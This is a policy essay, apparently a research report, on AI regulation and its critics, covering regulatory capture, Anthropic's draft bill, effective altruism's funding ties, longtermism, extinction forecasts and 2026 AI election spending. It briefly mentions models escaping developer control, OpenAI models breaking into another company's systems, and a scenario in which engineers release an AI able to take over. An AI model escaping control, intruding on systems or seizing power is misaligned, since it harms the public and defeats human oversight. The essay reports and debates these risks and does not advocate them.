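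Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have a better complaint. After releasing a model, they can't monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. SB 1047 would have left the original developer with duties for versions that other people had modified for less than $10 million. Meta might have stopped releasing its Llama models this way. A start-up with no legal duties under the bill could then have lost the free model it was building on, and companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have gained customers. SB 53 has much less of this effect because a developer can publish its safety plan and still release the model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers could bring the problem back, since a developer can stop distributing an open-weight model but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

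Anthropic has more to gain from measures against foreign competitors. Export controls make advanced chips scarcer for Chinese laboratories, some of which give away models that customers can use instead of Claude. The GAIN AI Act and a crackdown on distillation would also hold those laboratories back. These policies burden American AI developers very little and hurt their foreign rivals, so Anthropic's support for them is poor evidence of selflessness. They may well serve the public too, because there are serious security reasons for them, which many people with no stake in Anthropic accept.

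The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Andreessen co-founded, invests in AI companies that would save money under lighter rules. Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate complaints about capture are sincere, and cite the firm's as an example. A self-interested critic may still be right about who benefits from a rule, but companies can also profit from the absence of rules.

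### Has industry weakened the rules?

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules than strict ones. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers, campaigners and grantmakers, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They first asked what AI regulation should achieve, then which companies and trade groups were trying to influence it and what those groups wanted. Finally, they showed each interviewee a table of ways to exert influence and asked which mattered most at the time. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and two others settled any disagreements.

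The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but they agreed much less on the other goals, which ranged from innovation to community empowerment. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. They described exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of its developer, and reliance on self-regulation. One referred to efforts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold so that the Act would cover fewer of these models. Some worried about rules that put too much weight on one goal.

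Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss, came up as a channel for industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13, "academic capture" (influence through universities and think tanks) in 10, and management of the information that policymakers receive in nine. Policymakers' deference to people of high status and influence on the media each came up in seven.

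These figures show how many interviews mentioned each channel but don't measure how powerful it is, and the table probably prompted some of the answers. The sample was small and not random. The lead researcher was a fellow at RAND, which had taken money from Open Philanthropy, so a sceptic may also question the choice of interviewees. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy. Still, the interviews give much more support to the worry about weak rules than to Sacks's accusation.

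Industry has more lobbyists. According to figures that the study cites, the number working on AI in the US rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. Lawmakers have since rejected many safety proposals. In early 2026 the White House tried to stop a Republican-sponsored bill in Utah that Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* described as fairly light-touch. That September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while company chiefs signed a voluntary accord with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither episode proves that industry was responsible, because many Republicans dislike regulation anyway and some fear losing a race with China.

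The companies' own proposals are better evidence because they show what the companies want. OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, found that the plan covered the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the federal system would depend on. If Congress preempted state laws before settling those other parts, companies would escape state rules long before the federal ones worked.

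Critics made a similar complaint about the June draft of the Great American AI Act. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that it would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a "giveaway" to the AI industry. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would displace so many state laws.

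On October 16th 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Chen notes that no publicly disclosed AI accident has caused that much harm.

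The FRONTIER Act sets a similar harm threshold, so the figures alone do not make Anthropic's draft weak. The two bills differ more in who decides whether to restrict a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to it or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

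The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. The draft would preempt the state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, though he thinks its provisions on security, escaped models and automated research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

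Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill and that the draft left out some things the company would like. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still objects that lawmakers tend to treat a company's draft as a starting point, so a weak one lowers what they will ask for.

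The company had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, because it had clashed publicly with the Defense Department and an official could misuse a safety power to punish a company the government disliked. But the FRONTIER Act already reduces that danger by limiting first orders to 45 days and providing a right to a hearing, and fear of the government does not explain why evaluators should need no qualifications.

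Congress has not passed the draft, so it is only an attempt to influence policy. It also fits poorly with Sacks's picture of Anthropic, because a company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to ask for self-certified evaluators. Anthropic looks more like a company trying to limit what the government can do to it.

### Is the movement too close to Anthropic?

On November 19th 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Williams (2026) published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Besides making the argument in the title, Williams objected to the movement's willingness to let AI take charge of the future and called for humanists to lead instead. In a December post, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) described effective altruists as highly influential in both AI safety organisations and the leading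 AI companies, especially Anthropic.

People tend to go easy on their friends, former colleagues and likely future employers, so this criticism does not depend on anybody acting in bad faith. The ten interviews that mentioned academic capture are relevant because a think tank that softens its advice to suit a company can pass the company's influence on to lawmakers without a lobbyist meeting them.

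Staff move between the companies and the groups that watch them. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report underlies much of the argument about power-seeking AI, led a research team at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Joe Benton moved the other way, from Anthropic's safety team to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Moves into the companies, like Carlsmith's, are more worrying than moves like Benton's, which give auditors people who know how a company works.

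The stock listing has made the financial ties much larger. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. The 5 per cent of its shares that the company has promised to its Public Benefit Fund would have fallen in value from about $88 billion to not much more than $50 billion over those nine days. At the lower valuation, a law that reduced the share price by 1 per cent would cost the fund $500 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

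Anthropic's employees also plan to give away a lot of money. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) links to a TechCrunch report that the listing could bring charities $156 billion. Anthropic encourages new staff to commit part of their shares to charity. The writer Jasmine Sun spoke to dozens of employees and found that, when they talked about the listing, they mostly discussed where to donate their shares. Some have reportedly suggested they will give to organisations close to effective altruism. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026), a fierce critic of the movement, expects it to receive billions of dollars.

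Nobody yet knows how much of this money will reach groups that lobby on AI rather than charities with no say over frontier regulation, such as those fighting malaria. For the groups that do lobby, the risk of capture depends on when donors sell their shares. A foundation has little reason to protect Anthropic once it has sold its shares in the company and put the money into a broad index fund. It has more reason if it keeps the shares, as does a charity that hopes for another gift from Anthropic's staff next year.

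Many of the movement's members and grantees spoke out in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that closeness to Anthropic had not silenced them. Steven Adler of Guidelight told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode led the attack on the draft bill, although Encode gets money from a fund that relies mostly on Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

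*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter published around the listing, accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" while it raced to build superintelligence. Its signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of MIRI, who both want a ban on superintelligence, as well as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Geoffrey Irving also signed, although his organisation, Resolution, is receiving $160 million from early backers of Anthropic through Coefficient Giving.

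Even when some groups attack the company publicly, more cautious ones may be deciding not to write critical reports. Tegmark, Soares and Calvin all work for organisations that have closer ties to Tallinn than to Moskovitz, or that have large donors of their own. A better test would be whether groups that get most of their money from Anthropic's staff criticise the company as freely. Those gifts have only just become possible, so it is too early to tell.

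Anthropic argues that its closeness to the safety movement has changed the company more than it has changed the movement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei to Calvin. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that careful development can succeed and so raises the standard for everyone else. He lists costly choices from the previous year, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to the company's Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and the gift of shares to the benefit fund. He writes that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

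Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had signed deals for $500 billion in computing power, given up its unconditional promise to pause, and commented after Trump's September accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the changed promise as necessary flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the draft bill. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's good choices were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced it to make several of them. The "race to the top" also gives Anthropic a safety reason for almost anything that keeps it ahead, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting on principle or for profit.

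Coefficient Giving's policy of passing any shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default removes one obvious conflict, but it does not bind Anthropic's employees or the groups that hope for their donations. Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding for AI policy work so that researchers would not have to rely on industry, and for years the movement could say that its philanthropists provided it. If Anthropic's staff become the main donors, much of the money for monitoring AI companies will come from the success of one of them. Advocacy groups could answer part of the criticism by publishing these gifts, selling donated shares immediately and letting people with no stake in Anthropic decide what the groups say about the company.

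## Do the movement's philosophical commitments undermine its policy case?

An advocacy group with no financial stake in any AI company could still have goals that most voters reject. Critics who suspect this of effective altruists usually object to three ideas: that future people matter as much as people now alive, that we should choose whatever does the most good on average, and that a small chance of a vast disaster can therefore outweigh a guaranteed benefit. A person can hold any one of these ideas without the others, and many effective altruists do.

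### Where the ideas lead

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) and MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* (2022) are the best-known statements of longtermism. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* draws on them to reconstruct the usual argument, which is that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will on average be good, and that, other things being equal, a future with more good lives is better. If so, extinction would be an overwhelming loss even without counting the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

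The second idea is maximising expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. One project would certainly save 5,000 people today. Another would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which would save 10,000 lives on average (10^13 × 10^-9). Someone who counts future lives equally and maximises expected value has to choose the second project, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

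Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think this reasoning "overshoots" as a guide for governments. A state that took it seriously might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Voters would remove such a government. Ord disagrees that the argument overshoots. He thinks many moral views, including those based on what we owe to earlier generations, give us special reason not to be the generation that ends humanity.

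The public may find longtermism less alien than its critics assume. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But these answers don't show that people would make large financial sacrifices, such as giving up a pension, for the sake of future generations.

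### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the problem with these ideas is their origins. In a 2024 paper they used the acronym TESCREAL to group effective altruism and longtermism with five older or neighbouring movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism and rationalism. Most of these movements look forward to people using technology to overcome the limits of human biology, or to machines far more intelligent than people.

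Gebru and Torres based their case on the writings of leading figures, reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism and that the later movements inherited its outlook, including a preoccupation with IQ. They also find a religious pattern in the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task, will bring either paradise or doom. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they believe the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

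We can't judge whether an idea is true by its origins. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers now use both to measure racial discrimination. Evidence about what people in these movements believe today is more relevant, because prejudice could affect whose suffering they notice. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by several prominent figures, but these quotations can't show how common such views are among thousands of members.

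The TESCREAL bundle is also a poor guide to what someone wants from a law. Gebru and Torres list both Dustin Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen among its wealthy supporters, although Moskovitz has funded groups that want frontier rules and Andreessen's firm has fought them. Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the "doomers" and the boosters of AI share common origins. The two groups may well hope for similar things in the distant future, but they would still disagree over whether to require audits now.

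Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on the movement's history. They argue that engineers make a product safe by deciding what it is for and testing it for that purpose, which nobody can do properly for a system meant to do everything. They want developers to build well-defined systems for particular tasks instead. This would be stricter than most rules that groups close to effective altruism have asked for, and it would affect the same general-purpose models. MIRI, which belongs to one of the movements in what Gebru and Torres call the TESCREAL bundle, also wants companies to stop trying to build AGI, at least until someone can do it safely.

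### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes their editorial and a similar article in the Washington Post. Such critics are concerned about discriminatory hiring software, wrongful arrests after false face matches, and the people who label data and screen disturbing material for AI companies. TIME reports that Gebru's institute studies the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries. She thinks companies encourage talk of sentient machines partly to hide these workers.

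The objection is most persuasive when it is about scarce attention. Lawmakers can pass only a few technology bills a year, newspapers have limited space, and every hearing on rogue superintelligence could have been about surveillance instead. Companies may prefer to discuss superintelligence, because a firm that promises to save humanity from a future machine looks responsible while avoiding questions about its current products.

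*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests one part of this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, and their concern about immediate harms stayed high even after they had read the apocalyptic headlines. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

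A second study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), suggests that extinction warnings do little to stir the public. It tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. The study suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. If this is right, advocates who want a popular campaign should talk more about present harms, whatever they think of the far future.

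Neither study measured what happens in a legislature. Drafting two bills is harder for a committee than worrying about two problems is for a reader, and reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage. Frontier rules would most plausibly crowd out other protections through a bargain. The Great American AI Act draft, for example, would have added federal duties on catastrophic risk but blocked California's law on training data. Advocates who care only about extinction might accept such a trade too readily. So far, some groups with ties to the movement have resisted. ARI objected to the FRONTIER Act partly because it might weaken protections for patients and consumers.

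Some people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI still fear a catastrophe. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. Testing whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks addresses part of that danger. But a company could still sell a model that passes every such test to a government that wants to monitor its citizens, so addressing Franzen's worry would also require laws about who may use AI and for what.

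### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, criticise the forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, such as how often similar drivers have crashed. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit the Earth because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics relating size to frequency. They argue that human extinction from AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, which leaves only the third way, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

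They examined the 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The forecasters' written reasons looked much like anyone else's speculation about, for example, whether a machine might cool the planet to run its computers faster.

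A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two people who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But their forecasts would differ only on events that almost never happen, so their scores would be nearly identical. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

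They suspect that the errors tend to be overestimates, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. The risk then becomes a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, any probability above zero can justify any policy.

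Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uncertainty does not make the danger zero. A reader replied that uncertainty also affects their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since that is a forecast with no past cases behind it. They answered that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so the people who want restrictions must defend their numbers first. This is a good principle for most laws, but it is less decisive here because a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and someone has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

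The evidence has improved since the 2024 essay. OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems, and METR has measured how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. These findings bear on particular steps in the argument for catastrophe, but no one can convert them into a probability of extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk above 10 per cent within a decade. He called this a personal estimate, and lawmakers should treat it that way.

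Most frontier rules do not require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. SB 53's duties depend on computing power and revenue, so someone who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent can comply with the law or vote for it as easily as someone who puts it at 50 per cent. The objection applies more to the FRONTIER Act, because its licensed auditors would have to weigh a model's benefits against the probability of catastrophe. They might find useful data on a known type of cyberattack, but for loss of control they would have little more evidence than the tournament's forecasters had.

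Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible, and Kapoor has since found a good deal of common ground with people who fear superintelligence. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports transparency from developers, independent audits and a ban on letting AI improve itself unmonitored. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), but argue that society's resilience is the most neglected defence. They support much of the movement's legislative agenda without accepting its forecasts.

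### The case for people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more about catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They use the same cost-benefit method that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Officials estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to cut that risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

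Taking $13 million as the value and 340 million as the US population, the calculation for a disaster that would kill everyone is short:

340 million × $13 million ≈ $4.4 quadrillion

$4.4 quadrillion × 1/10,000 ≈ $440 billion

A policy that cut the chance of everyone dying by one in 10,000 would therefore be worth up to about $440 billion to Americans, because it would save 34,000 of them on average. That figure excludes people in other countries and people not yet born.

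Shulman and Thornley's own version is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of fewer than nine billion, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying. They assume that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cut the risk over a decade by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Because the benefits come later than the costs, they discount the benefits by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, compared with a cost of less than $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if children born in the meantime are not counted.

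The weak point is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of this figure would need more space than they had. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Their starting estimate of the danger from AI comes largely from Ord, who put the existential risk at 10 per cent over a century, the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. For pandemics, they can avoid relying on such forecasts by using the historical record, which AI lacks. Something as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, and they calculate that preventing outbreaks of that size would by itself justify the pandemic measures.

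The package also contains hardly any regulation of AI, so a reader could accept every figure in it and still oppose licences. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which up to $10 billion would go to research on AI safety and governance. Most of the money is for vaccines, protective equipment and a system for detecting new viruses in waste water.

A lawmaker can apply the method to a particular rule by asking how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to cover its cost. Suppose a law on safety plans costs five large companies $10 million a year each. With everyone's lives valued at $4.4 quadrillion in total, the law would break even if each year's spending cut the chance of extinction by about one in 88 million. A pause that cost the economy $1 trillion would need to cut it by about one in 4,400, a reduction 20,000 times as large.

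A rule might also increase the risk. If there is a 60 per cent chance that it cuts the risk by one in 10,000 and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the average cut is only one in 50,000, worth about $88 billion, and at even odds the average cut is zero. Evidence about whether a costly rule works therefore matters as much as evidence about the danger, and the movement's philosophers have no special insight into how well rules work.

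The philosophy sometimes changes the policy conclusion. Roughly three million Americans die each year. Suppose AI could soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a strict rule would delay this by a year but cut the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. The delay would result in 300,000 deaths, almost nine times the 34,000 lives the rule would save on average. Someone who counts only present people should therefore oppose the rule, while someone who also counts 10 trillion future people would value the same cut in risk at a billion lives, which far outweighs the harm from the delay. The movement's case for publishing safety plans doesn't need longtermism, but its case for a long pause might, unless the danger is much larger than one in 10,000, as many supporters of a pause think it is.

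### Would utilitarians let AI replace us?

In his September 2026 AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accused many people at AI companies of a more disturbing commitment, to total utilitarianism. This is the view that we should maximise the sum of pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. If AI systems became sentient, their pleasure would count as much as ours. If they also got far more pleasure than we do from the same resources, the greatest total might come from a universe full of happy machines with no people in it.

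Hendrycks cites a paper by Nick Bostrom and the same Carl Shulman who helped write the cost-benefit argument. He says the paper describes a compromise in which such machines would get 99.99 per cent of resources and people the rest. He notes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished human extinction from the extinction of all intelligence that originated on Earth. A future in which humanity dies out but AIs thrive is a disaster only in the first sense.

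This could matter even if few utilitarians wanted extinction. Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep AI permanently under human control. Utilitarian engineers might then release a system able to take over if they believed that AI would govern better and that the vote would deprive trillions of future minds of happiness. They could hope that people would survive and still think the risk worth taking. He therefore considers utilitarianism in the industry an "insider threat".

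The essay has less evidence that anyone would do this. Hendrycks quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally better, but this is one person's guess. Hendrycks also lists marriages and friendships between effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders, but these are not evidence of what those people would do with a sentient machine. He quotes Tom Davidson as saying that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single dictator.

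A consistent utilitarian also has strong reasons to want AI safety rules now. A system that escapes control would pursue whatever goals its training gave it, and there is no reason to expect those goals to include anybody's happiness. The system itself might not be sentient. Utilitarians and the general public should therefore agree about preventing an accidental takeover. They could disagree later if developers learned to build machines that were both reliable and happy.

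His proposed remedy is more worrying than the rules he supports. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the government might block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies. Officials would then have to judge researchers by their moral philosophy, and a future administration could use the same power against people with other beliefs. Using access controls and logs to limit what any employee can do alone would guard against both utilitarian saboteurs and foreign spies, without examining anyone's beliefs.

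Hendrycks's career is evidence that the policies do not depend on the philosophy. His center's action fund co-sponsored SB 1047, and he wants strict rules because he wants humans to survive and stay in charge.

### When the advocates' goals matter

Rejecting an argument because of who made it is a mistake. Shulman's work on machines that would be happier than people does not change the value of 340 million lives, and anyone can check the multiplication. Readers who distrust him can use a lower probability and see whether a proposal still passes a cost-benefit test.

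But a voter who is deciding whether to give people power should care about what those people want, because a law cannot settle every question in advance, and officials or engineers will use their own judgement on the rest. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" might use the government to burden the present generation for the sake of future ones.

Shulman and Thornley therefore ask longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever extra spending citizens would willingly fund to benefit future generations. If Americans would each pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from catastrophe. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay more. The proposal is sensible, but nobody can commit a loose movement to it, and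 voluntary commitments can weaken, as Anthropic's did when it retreated from its unconditional pledge on dangerous models. Shulman and Thornley also suggest writing the test into statutes and executive orders, which would bind officials whatever their philosophy.

The advocates' private goals matter more when a rule creates more discretion. A transparency law such as SB 53 gives the movement's members almost none. The FRONTIER Act would create more through its auditors and emergency powers. Staff at an AI company have the most, because they decide which values to train into a model that hundreds of millions of people may use, and few outsiders can see how they do so.

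Some opponents of regulation have unusual philosophies too. Hendrycks quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying of AI that "we should not resist succession". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, according to openparliament.ca. If even a small share of the people building these systems think that way, they would be freer to act on it without regulation than under a law with outside auditors.

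## What did the advocates' election spending achieve in 2026?

Supporters and opponents of AI rules both spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, which decided who would write those rules in the next Congress. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent more. In November, the Democrats backed by their main network won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year and voters were angry about data centres, so the results are weak evidence that the spending helped their candidates.

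### How the money moves

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit usually does not have to name its own. If a company gives $10 million to such a nonprofit, which passes the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the nonprofit as the donor. Critics call this "dark money". The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found that nonprofits and shell companies that hide their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024.

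Each of the two main AI networks has a nonprofit, a lead super PAC and a separate arm for each party, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White that tracks political spending by technology companies.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a second $25 million gift, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

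The rival network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of its super PACs. The network's main ties to effective altruism are Anthropic and Brad Carson. Carson leads its Democratic arm and also Americans for Responsible Innovation, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads the Republican arm.

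Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This condition may not make much difference. Suppose a nonprofit plans to spend $10 million from other donors on lobbying. If a company gives it another $10 million for lobbying only, the nonprofit can send the first $10 million to a super PAC. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened at Public First Action, which doesn't publish detailed enough accounts.

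Donor reports can also arrive too late to help voters. Super PACs must disclose large election spending within a day or two but can take months to disclose their donors. In July, Citation Needed's tracker showed that Public First's three super PACs had spent $20.8 million but reported raising only $9.2 million.

The recipients of the money can be just as hard to identify. In May the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-finance rules, filed an FEC complaint against Leading the Future's two party arms. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that the two arms sent more than 90 per cent of their spending, over $10 million, to two Delaware corporations. The corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

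Two newer groups, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, also spent money against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage classifies both as populist. AI-industry employees and two teachers' unions fund Guardrails, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. None of their leaders or known donors links either group to effective altruism.

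Some individual donors have ties to effective altruism. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he began giving because he feared Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the elections range from under $50 million to more than $180 million because they count different things. The narrowest covers independent expenditures, which is money a group spends for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the news site takes these figures directly from FEC records. By November 6th, this spending came to $44.4 million for groups Transformer calls "pro-safety" and $27.9 million for those it calls "pro-innovation". The pro-safety figure includes the two populist groups, so it overstates what the groups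 close to effective altruism spent.

Curi's mid-October figure of $48 million for the safety side is higher than the later figure, presumably because it also includes individual donors, such as AI researchers.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million by September to super PACs and nonprofits close to the industry. The total covers donations to both sides, whether or not the groups had spent them. If it includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, more than a fifth came from a company that wants more regulation, so it would be wrong to cite the $180 million as the cost of the campaign against AI rules.

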